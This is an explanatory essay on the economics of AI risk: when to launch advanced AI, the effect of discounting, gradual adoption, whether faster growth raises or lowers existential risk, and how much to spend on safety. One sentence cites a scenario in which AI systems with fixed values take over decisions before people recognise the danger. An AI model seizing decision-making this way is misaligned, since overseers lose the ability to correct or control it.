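At a 20% risk, the threshold is 0.08 points a year when ρ = 0 and about 2.5 points when ρ = 3%. An impersonal planner who does not discount is therefore far more patient than one who counts only living people, but most of that difference disappears when ρ = 3%. In the example with the 15-month pause, an impersonal planner would wait another 36 years if ρ = 0, until the risk had fallen to about 2%, but would launch after 14 months if ρ = 3%.

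Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued for even more patience, concluding that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling space. He estimated that the stars in our local supercluster could support so many people that each second's delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it.

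That figure assumes that waiting is safe and that later welfare has full weight. Changing either assumption reduces it enormously. The next table shows roughly how long a delay each planner would accept to lower the launch risk by one point, starting from 20%:

| Who counts, and what the launch offers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, longer lives of the same quality | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |
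| People alive today, longer lives twice as good | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Everyone, with a 0.1% yearly extinction hazard until launch | 12 years | 6 years | 5 months |
| Everyone, with no such hazard | over 10 million years | 12 years | 5 months |

Either a yearly hazard of 0.1% or a rate of pure time preference (ρ) of 0.1% cuts the delay that a one-percentage-point gain in safety can justify from millions of years to about 12. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his view of how much potential value is wasted could accommodate some discounting. The preference for safety over speed is more sensitive to discounting, because any constant positive rate puts a modest limit on that delay.

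### Objections to counting only living people

Bostrom is best known for work on the long-term future, so the premise of his new paper surprised many readers. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom presents calculations that favour rapid development but leaves himself a "deniability clause", since he can answer any objection by saying he was only exploring one moral view. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they put off, and he fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally.

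Haggstrom also objects that the models measure well-being and largely leave out what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that consent does not appear in the paper. This is a serious gap, because a calculation about average life expectancy can't show that a company may impose a gamble on people who would refuse it.

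His example of launching immediately at a 95% risk is less representative. In the undiscounted model with no improvement in quality of life, launching immediately at that risk is the best choice only if safety work removes less than about 0.06% of the remaining risk each year. The person-affecting argument is also not entirely new. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that anyone who counts only existing people must balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age, and should therefore put more emphasis on speed.

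A reader on an online forum raised a different problem. A footnote in the 2026 paper lets p stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. The model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the 3% who survive the second could have descendants.

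Bostrom replied that the 97% result shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models add some of the missing considerations. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. That distinction may explain some of the horror at the second deal, but it doesn't answer the point about descendants. Jones's models would also treat the two deals as equivalent.

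Other readers pointed out that existing people care about humanity's future, so a model of their interests should include that concern. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth studying as part of a more complicated position. He added that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

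A compromise between the two views, short of full longtermism, is enough to justify a much longer wait. Suppose a planner with ρ = 0 values the whole future of humanity after a successful launch at ten times the 1,400 years of life that each living person stands to gain. With a 20% launch risk and a 0.1% yearly extinction hazard from other causes, the waiting threshold falls from 1.9 points a year to about 0.25. If the future counts only as much as the gains to living people, the threshold still falls by about half, to 1.0.

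### Waiting in order to learn

The planner can also learn by waiting, even if the delay makes the technology no safer. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this for decisions about developing wild land. A government that preserves a valley today can still build on it later, but a government that builds can't restore the valley if it proves more valuable than expected. They showed that the chance to learn adds to the value of preservation, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

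Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is something to learn. The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible. This matters for AI because deaths that occur during a delay are irreversible.

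Testing a dangerous technology is much more valuable when people can use the result to make it safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a finished system has a fatal flaw, and that a perfect test would reveal it. Bostrom's life expectancies are 40 years without the system and 1,400 with a safe one, so launching immediately gives an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years of life. If a flawed system could never be repaired, the test could only save people's remaining 40 years, and with no discounting they should wait only about three and a half months for the result. If researchers could repair the flaw within ten years of finding it, the test would be worth waiting more than seven years for.

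Discounting changes the answer again. At ρ = 3%, with no improvement in quality of life, people should wait almost seven years for the test even if repair is impossible. This is because the 40 years that the test protects start now, while most of the 1,400 years are so far away that discounting leaves them with little value.

The best policy also depends on how people learn about the danger. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that in Arrow and Fisher's original problem, information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can discover a danger only by using the technology, they learn nothing about it under a complete ban. A small, reversible trial may then be better than waiting or full deployment.

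In a more realistic version of safety testing, Bostrom assumes that the system's starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. A new test takes place each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, and the probability of failing equals the current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, while a failure raises it to 64%. From one test, the planner learns a good deal about whether the system is terrible, but little about whether its risk is 10% or 20%.

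Under the best policy, the planner usually launches after a short delay if the technology keeps passing its tests and waits longer if it fails, which would be impossible with a fixed launch date. Bostrom notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

### Adopting a technology gradually

Deployment can be gradual. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster eventually reveals it, and some of the sectors that have switched can't go back.

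In the main example, the chance that the danger exists is 20%, and if it does, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. If no disaster has occurred after 20 years, the probability that the danger exists falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The least harmful sectors should therefore adopt first, and the more harmful ones later.

Let Q_old and Q_new be what a sector produces with each technology, and h the current yearly hazard of a disaster. Let s be the chance that the sector could not switch back, and d the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of its output. If d is at least 1, the sector should adopt when

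Q_new − Q_old > h · s · [Q_old/(ρ − g_old) + (d − 1) · Q_new/(ρ − g_new)]

The left side is the extra output this year, and the right side is the expected loss from being unable to switch back, which includes the old technology's future output and all later net damage from the new one. Acemoglu and Lensman set s at 50%, let d range from 1 to 5 across sectors, and assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

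Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage it can do grows with its power. When the technology's growth rate is close to ρ, the present value of each year's damage hardly falls over time, so the total harm from a permanent mistake is extremely large. The benefits are also so large and long-lasting that a few years' delay makes little difference to their total.

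This result depends heavily on the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman use a ρ of 4%, and applying their rule at 6% reverses the comparison:

| Years until every sector adopts | New technology improves 2.6% a year | 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 4% | 43 | 59 |
| ρ = 6% | 31 | 24 |

When ρ is 4%, it exceeds the faster growth rate by only 0.2 points, so a permanent loss is worth 500 times its first year. When ρ is 6%, the loss is worth only about 45 times its first year. The model also requires ρ to be higher than the growth rate, so it doesn't apply to a planner with ρ = 0, or to the 10% growth that Jones considers unless ρ is above 10%.

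Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 4% rate to match an interest rate, so it is not really a measure of pure time preference either. They set γ at zero, and a higher γ would give less weight to future damage measured in goods. Their model therefore suits harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and mass unemployment better than extinction, which destroys more than output.

The advice to adopt gradually is more reliable than the exact dates. It still holds when the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, although faster growth then speeds up adoption in the sectors concerned. Companies will usually adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm they might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax tailored to each sector could correct this. A single tax for all sectors could delay adoption but could not change the order in which sectors adopt. If the most harmful uses are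 also the most profitable, a temporary ban on those uses may therefore work better.

They also assume that society learns at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. If use itself reveals the dangers, some early adoption in low-risk sectors would be worthwhile as an experiment. If wider use makes a disaster more likely, the planner should go more slowly.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

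Every waiting rule so far requires an estimate of how quickly safety work lowers the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator without such an estimate. In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard of permanently losing control of AI will stay below a ceiling, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. That limit is roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

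The numbers follow a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. The probability of catastrophe over that period is 75%. Gan treats these figures as judgments, not estimates, and mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median answers for the probability of catastrophe were between 5% and 10%.

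The danger in the model consists of state risk, which lasts as long as a system of a given power is in use, and transition risk, which comes from each step to a stronger system. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. Without it, the state risk of the final system alone would be 57 times the ceiling of about 4.9% a month, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. If safety research is as productive as the scenario implies, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with all computing power devoted to the research, for a total of at least 17.2 months.

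Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the permitted delay of 12 months it can last at most 30. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario implies, no policy can meet the limits on both danger and delay. The regulator would have to accept more danger or a longer delay.

Gan also finds a policy that keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as in the scenario. Under this policy, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. At 69% productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. Customers receive nothing until development ends at month 30, and lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had over five years.

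Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the value lost to the promises. If the regulator could rule out research productivity below the scenario's level, seven and a half months of initial safety work would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value. The probability of catastrophe would again be about 8%, because the company would use the better evidence to save time and computing power instead of lowering the risk further.

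The best time to pause depends on whether early safety knowledge still works on later systems. If it does, a 12-month pause at the very start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Gan finds that no later pause of the same kind does better. If instead the productivity of safety research triples as systems improve, and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause starts after about nine months and lowers the probability to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at the start. "Swift to harbor" therefore has some support in this model, but only when both conditions hold, and the gain from pausing later is small.

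A one-year delay that lowers the risk by 60 percentage points would be worthwhile under any of the moral views and discount rates in the earlier tables, where the highest threshold for a year's delay was 2.9 points. At the scenario's productivity, ordinary safety research removes about 64% of later risk each year. In Bostrom's simplest model, with that rate and a starting risk of 75%, a planner who cared only about living people would wait about 3.4 years and launch at a risk of roughly 2%. With ρ = 3% and life twice as good after launch, the planner would still wait 2.9 years. In this scenario, the fear of a rival catching up limits the delay to one year, well before impatience or the deaths of people now alive would justify a launch.

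## Does faster technological progress raise or lower total risk?

Delaying a dangerous technology also keeps the world at its present level of technology for longer, and that level has dangers of its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that anyone who cares about humanity's long-run survival should therefore usually want technology as a whole to advance faster. They set out their full model in December 2024 and published a revised paper a year later.

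### Time spent at each level of technology

Their simplest model covers only state risk, which is danger that lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. The hazard h depends on the level of technology, A, and on nothing else. Adding up the hazard over levels of technology instead of years gives the same cumulative risk, X:

X = ∫ h(A_t) dt = ∫ h(A)/s(A) dA

Here s(A) is the speed of progress at level A, so 1/s(A) is the time the world spends there. If progress never stops, the world passes through every level once. Faster progress shortens the time at each level without changing the hazard there, so it can't raise X.

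Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 100 years of fairly safe technology ahead, then 50 dangerous years, and then complete safety:

| Stage | Yearly hazard | Years at present speed | Years at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly safe | 0.01% | 100 | 50 |
| Dangerous | 1% | 50 | 25 |
| Safe | 0 | for ever | for ever |
| Total chance of catastrophe | | 40% | 23% |

Sixty years from now, people on the faster path might well think that speeding up was a mistake, because they would face a hazard of 1% a year, a hundred times what they would have faced at the old speed. The benefit would come later, when they would already be safe but people on the slower path would still be in danger.

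By contrast, a boom that later reverses would raise total risk. If the world jumped to the dangerous stage for ten years and then fell back to its old path, it would face ten extra years of 1% annual risk and avoid almost no risk later.

If the hazard falls so slowly that catastrophe is certain, a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one may make the total hazard over time, X, finite and survival possible. Permanent stagnation can make catastrophe certain even when progress would have led to safety, because it fixes the hazard at its current level for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would probably end in disaster.

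### Why richer societies might become safer

Nothing so far explains why technology should ever become safe, and the record since 1945 gives little reason to expect it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production method or paying for pandemic detection. Technology would allow consumption of A, and the planner chooses the share x that people actually consume. The hazard is

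h = k · A^α · x^β

The constant k sets the scale, α measures how much new technology raises the hazard, and β measures how much restraint lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so the hazard would fall if people kept their consumption fixed and put all further gains into safety.

Giving up 1% of consumption, C, costs 1% of C · u′(C), which equals C^(1−γ), and it cuts the hazard by about β%. Let V be the expected discounted welfare of the whole future. The planner gives up consumption until the cost equals the benefit:

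C^(1−γ) = β · h · V, so h = C^(1−γ)/(βV)

A poor society values extra consumption so highly that it gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises as technology improves. When people are richer, sacrificing the same percentage of their consumption reduces their welfare less (if γ is above 1), and they have a better future to lose. Both changes push the hazard down, so it rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

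Survival is possible only if γ is above 1. V then approaches a ceiling and the hazard falls exponentially. Catastrophe is certain if γ is exactly 1, because the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, or if γ is below 1, because the hazard settles at a positive level.

In the main example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, α is 1, β is 2 and ρ is 2%. The hazard is 0.1% today and peaks at about 0.18% in 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. A century after the peak, the planner gives up about 70% of potential consumption, which would take far stricter regulation than any country has now. Survival in this example also requires technology to keep growing quickly. If it grew only as a power of time, t^n, n would have to be greater than 5.

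### What the discount rate changes

The hazard eventually falls at any positive ρ, because even an impatient planner doesn't want people to die soon. But a lower ρ raises V, which makes safety worth buying earlier. The same economy gives roughly these results at other rates:

| Pure time preference | Hazard peaks in | Peak hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 years | 0.12% | 78% |
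| 2% | 25 years | 0.18% | 65% |
| 4% | 47 years | 0.28% | 50% |

Growth has a much smaller effect here than lowering ρ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Matching the effect of a cut in ρ from 2% to 1% would require a jump of more than a century. They write that raising the level of technology and lowering ρ can have comparable effects, but in their model an equal proportional change in each has the same long-run effect only if γ is 2 + α/(β − α), which is 3 in this economy, twice the value they use.

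The discount rate also matters when nobody is managing the risk. In the earlier three-stage example, doubling the speed of progress nearly halves the total risk but brings the danger forward by 50 years. With constant welfare per year, a planner with ρ = 0.5% prefers the faster path, which is worth 167 years of present welfare, compared with 156 for the slower path. At ρ = 2% the planner prefers the slower path, which is worth 48 years, compared with 47 for the faster one. The break-even rate is about 1%. This comparison leaves out that faster progress would also make people richer sooner. An impatient society could therefore have reason to slow down even when speed improves humanity's long-run chances. This conflict does not arise in the model with policy and state risk only, because the planner can always decline to use a new technology and spend the gains on safety.

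### The earlier version

Aschenbrenner began this work alone, as a student at Columbia University. In the first draft, from 2019, society divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety, and the hazard is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is total consumption and H is total safety output. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If ε is below β, risk falls as the economy grows, even if the share of resources going to safety never changes.
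- If ε is somewhat above β, risk rises at first, and survival depends on moving people into safety work. With γ above 1, even an impatient society moves them fast enough to have a chance.
- If ε is far above β, catastrophe is certain whatever society does.

Aschenbrenner thought the middle case was the most likely, because risk seemed to have grown over the past century even though the share of effort going to safety had probably risen too. But he found the last case "surprisingly possible". On the lowest estimate he cites for the returns to research, that case would require ε to be only one and a half times β.

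He presented the idea to a wider audience in *Securing posterity*, a 2020 essay in Works in Progress. He compared the mild, brief restrictions of the 1918 influenza pandemic with the much larger sacrifices people made against COVID-19, and attributed the difference to rising wealth. He also calculated that doubling people's consumption might improve safety as much as cutting their discount rate from 2% to 1.4%. In the 2024 example, doubling the level of technology has the same long-run effect as a smaller cut, to about 1.7%. He acknowledged that faster growth could raise the risk for several hundred years before lowering it, and warned that safety against extinction is a global public good, which governments may fail to provide.

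### Risk from the steps themselves

Transition risk comes from moving to a new technology and ends once the move is complete. If ten experiments each have a 1% chance of destroying the world, the total risk is about 9.6% whether scientists run them over ten years or in one. Speed therefore has no effect on total risk, and the only way to avoid the risk is to stop before the experiments. Jones's launch model has this form.

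Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with the speed of progress to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time that the danger lasts, so the total changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). When a planner is already restricting consumption, faster progress also prompts tighter restrictions. For a brief acceleration with γ = 1.5 and β = 2, this is how the risk endured over a given stretch of progress compares with the risk at the old speed:

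| ζ | Without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 54% |
| 1 | 100% | 57% |
| 2 | 200% | 66% |

The last column is optimistic because, in this model, one sacrifice reduces the danger from every experiment under way at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy. They conclude only that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk, and that good policy can make speed safer.

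Real technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Suppose that crossing a dangerous period at today's speed adds 0.10 to cumulative risk through the state of technology and 0.05 through the steps, and that ζ is 2. At s times today's speed, the total is 0.10/s + 0.05s, which is lowest when s is about 1.4. If the state risk were 0.01 instead, the safest speed would be about 0.45 times today's. The December 2025 version makes the general point, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite but is above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in the abstract that this rate "may easily be high". As the second case shows, it may also be lower than the present rate.

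### When safety can't keep up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of acceleration making catastrophe certain. Let the hazard be A · (1 + t)^(−2), so that more technology always means more danger, while safety improves with the calendar, however fast technology moves. Let technology grow as (1 + t)^n. The hazard is then (1 + t)^(n−2), and its sum over all time is 1/(1 − n) if n is below 1 and infinite otherwise. With every hazard scaled down to a tenth, the results are:

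| Growth of technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 90% |
| n = 0.5 | 0.2 | 82% |
| n = 1.5 | infinite | 0 |

On the fastest path, the hazard falls every year, but so slowly that the chance of surviving is 16% for the first 100 years and 0.2% for 1,000 years. Stagnation is the safest choice here because safety keeps improving after technology stops advancing.

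This example matters for AI because some protections may depend more on how much time passes than on how fast AI develops. Governments need time to negotiate treaties and train inspectors, and some safety research may need years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", as Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports. His argument is about the relative speed of danger and protection, which the result on accelerating everything together does not address.

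### How much depends on the hazard formula

Thorstad doubts that growing wealth will make the present danger temporary. According to Harris, he objects that the early model ties risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A society could stop consuming more and still learn how to make a deadlier virus. The 2024 version of the model partly addresses this objection by having technology raise the hazard directly. But it still assumes that giving up consumption can lower the hazard faster than technology raises it. If β were no larger than α, only a collapse in consumption could prevent catastrophe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner count such a collapse as another way of destroying civilisation.

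Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate β using an assessment by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut that decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. This would remove about 5% of the risk for 0.06% of world consumption, which implies a β of at least 87. If the assessment is right, it is strong evidence that the first safety measures are cheap, but it provides little evidence about whether the last ones will be. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that it doesn't justify a constant β.

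The conclusion holds under some changes to the formula. In one alternative, each unit of safety output is an independent safeguard that can fail, and the hazard again rises and then falls exponentially. But nobody has measured how the hazard responds to wealth or technology over centuries, and the exponents could change. Safety methods might be weak now and powerful later, or people might switch to safer kinds of consumption. Someone using exponents estimated from the last century could then conclude that catastrophe is certain when it isn't, or the reverse.

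The model's assumption of a single planner is a bigger problem. In a discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter cites Shulman's objection that the model treats risk policy as a global, collective decision to maximise utility. In practice, governments and companies fund safety, and each bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. This reply applies to state risk, and a severe failure is plausible. Growiec and Prettner describe one possibility, in which AI systems with fixed values take over decisions before anyone recognises that rising consumption is dangerous, so growing wealth never leads to more spending on safety.

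A reader in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* asks what happens if risk is low now but will peak at a very high level, perhaps because of AI. Suppose stagnation means a permanent yearly hazard of 0.01%, and progress means an immediate 20% risk followed by a yearly hazard of one in a million. With constant welfare and ρ = 0, progress is worth 800,000 years of present welfare and stagnation only 10,000. But at any ρ above about 0.04%, stagnation is better. The claim that stagnation is the greater danger is correct over an unlimited horizon, but when today's hazard is this low, only an extremely patient planner would act on it.

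### How advocates of acceleration use the argument

Marginal Revolution recommended Aschenbrenner's essay in a 2020 post titled *Stagnation is the real risk*, a much stronger claim than the model supports. 2PM, a business blog, uses the 2025 version to advise executives: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." It adds that slowing progress usually makes civilisational failure more likely. The finding that zero growth is unsafe does not establish this, since the safest speed of progress could be above zero but below the current one.

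*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please! on the 2024 version, applies the argument to AI and concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." Its reasoning is that if safe development takes ten steps, finishing them in five years instead of 20 reduces exposure to danger. This is true if the danger comes from the time spent between steps. If it comes from the steps themselves, going faster may lower total risk, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on how sharply the hazard rises with speed.

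The theorem covers a balanced acceleration, in which dangerous and protective technologies all arrive sooner by the same proportion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that bringing only the risky inventions forward does not necessarily lower risk. They suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding or slowing all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that several years of such selective development could be very valuable if transformative AI is near. AI that sped up every kind of research, including protective research, would come closer to the balanced case, but nobody has shown that it would speed up dangerous and protective technologies by the same proportion.

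Current proposals for slowing AI are also narrower than the economy-wide slowdown that the paper warns about. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan discuss preparing to slow the automation of AI research. They think good preparation might let AI capabilities progress faster and spread more widely than today. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts that technological stagnation is risky but leaves open whether to accelerate, favour protective technologies or shut AI down, since each trades some risks for others.

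The paper also does not support opposition to regulation, because growth lowers risk in its model partly by bringing severe regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and write that their paper gives no reason to agree with him if he thinks society should never give up much consumption for safety.

In the main example, a ten-year jump in all technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If speeding up AI alone raised the one-time risk of catastrophe by even two points, that would outweigh the gain from the whole jump. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause lowers the risk by 60 points if computing power is moved to safety research. That scenario may be far too pessimistic, but a pause would need only a small fraction of that effect to outweigh the risk from ten more years at today's level of technology.

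## How much to spend on reducing the risk

A country can lower the risk from AI by delaying its development, or by paying for safety research, testing and security while development continues. Jones studies the second option in his 2025 paper on AI's existential risk. He assumes that AI is coming and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making AI safer. His main results count only the interests of people alive today.

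### What it is worth to remove a 1% risk

At the usual value of $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. GDP per person is about $86,000 a year, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's income, or between 5% and 6% of their income every year for two decades. The sum is so large because an average American has about 40 years left to live.

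Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At the same ratio, a 1% risk would justify giving up 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. That is far less than $100,000 a person, but he acknowledges there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he used an initial mortality estimate of 0.44% and calculated that Americans should have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

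The comparison has another weakness. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give the vaccines they paid for to their own citizens first. Work that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that pay nothing, so each country may be less willing to pay for it.

### The spending rule

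The right amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, a country has income y for a period of T years. It spends x on safety and consumes c = y − x. At the end of the period, AI causes extinction with probability p(x), which falls as spending rises. If V is the welfare of the life people then have left, the planner maximises

u(c) + (1 − p(x)) · e^(−ρT) · V

Another dollar for safety costs u′(c) in welfare now and raises the chance of getting V later. The planner should keep spending until the two are equal:

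u′(c) = −p′(x) · e^(−ρT) · V

Let s be the share of income that goes to safety, and let η be the percentage by which p falls when spending rises by 1%. Let L be the discounted value of remaining life as a multiple of consumption, or e^(−ρT)V/(c · u′(c)). Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c · u′(c) gives

s/(1 − s) = η · p · L

The ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the effectiveness of spending multiplied by the risk and by the value of remaining life. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is 1.8%.

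For his full results, Jones assumes that spending cannot remove some of the risk, and that each extra year's worth of GDP spent removes a constant fraction of the removable risk that remains. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He sets ρ at 1% and γ at 2. The best share to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if the planner also counts one future generation of today's size.

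He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from a range of 0 to 2% and varying the value of life, the time available and the effectiveness of spending. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, either because the risk is tiny or because money hardly reduces it. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the baseline buys three dollars' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero if spending were one-fifth as effective.

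### A mix-up of years and decades

These annual figures are too high given the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that cut is worth $25,000 a person, but it would cost $86,000 a person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 a person and reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth at most $33,000 a person.

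The mistake is in L. Remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption but only 18 times a decade's. Spending and consumption in the model are totals for the whole decade, yet Jones uses the yearly multiple (reduced to about 122, because people will be ten years older and the benefit comes later). This gives safety spending ten times too much credit. With matching units, his equation gives these results:

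| Case | Jones's equation, share of GDP a year | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% risk (baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 1% risk, one future generation counted | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

At the baseline effectiveness, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.4%. A rough recalculation suggests that spending nothing would be best in more than four in five simulations, instead of one in three. If the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, another case that Jones considers, some spending would be worthwhile in about half of them.

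Large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is higher, or the spending more effective, than the baseline assumes. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are higher, ranging from 5% to 10%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, the corrected simple rule also still supports spending 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion for the United States.

### Why the discount rate matters little here

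In this model, the benefit of safety spending comes in only ten years, when the catastrophe would have happened. Welfare in ten years has 90% of the weight of welfare today at ρ = 1%, and 74% at ρ = 3%. With the value of life held fixed, tripling the discount rate therefore cuts willingness to pay by only 18%. At a 5% risk, it lowers the corrected spending share from 8.3% to about 6.1%.

Holding the value of life fixed is reasonable because it comes from what people pay for safety. Someone who buys a safer car is weighing distant years of life against money now, so the $10 million reflects their own discounting. A planner who thinks people discount more heavily must also conclude that they value each year more highly, or they would not pay so much. Over 40 years, $10 million implies about $300,000 for each year at a 1% rate and $430,000 at 3%. With these yearly values, raising ρ from 1% to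 3% reduces the present value of the last 30 years by only 12%, from $7.1 million to $6.3 million.

Discounting matters again when the planner counts everyone who might ever live. If population and welfare stay constant, raising ρ from 1% to 3% cuts the value of a permanent future that starts in ten years by nearly three quarters.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and longtermism

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley test the $400 billion package that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cited against the rules that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. The package would pay for vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research. It is expected to cut the next decade's risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

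An average American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The package would pass the test at any discount rate up to about 12%, or just under 10% if only Americans already alive count. With the assumptions they consider more realistic (a risk reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

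Their weakest estimate is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of them. This is plausible, but they have no data on how often such measures work.

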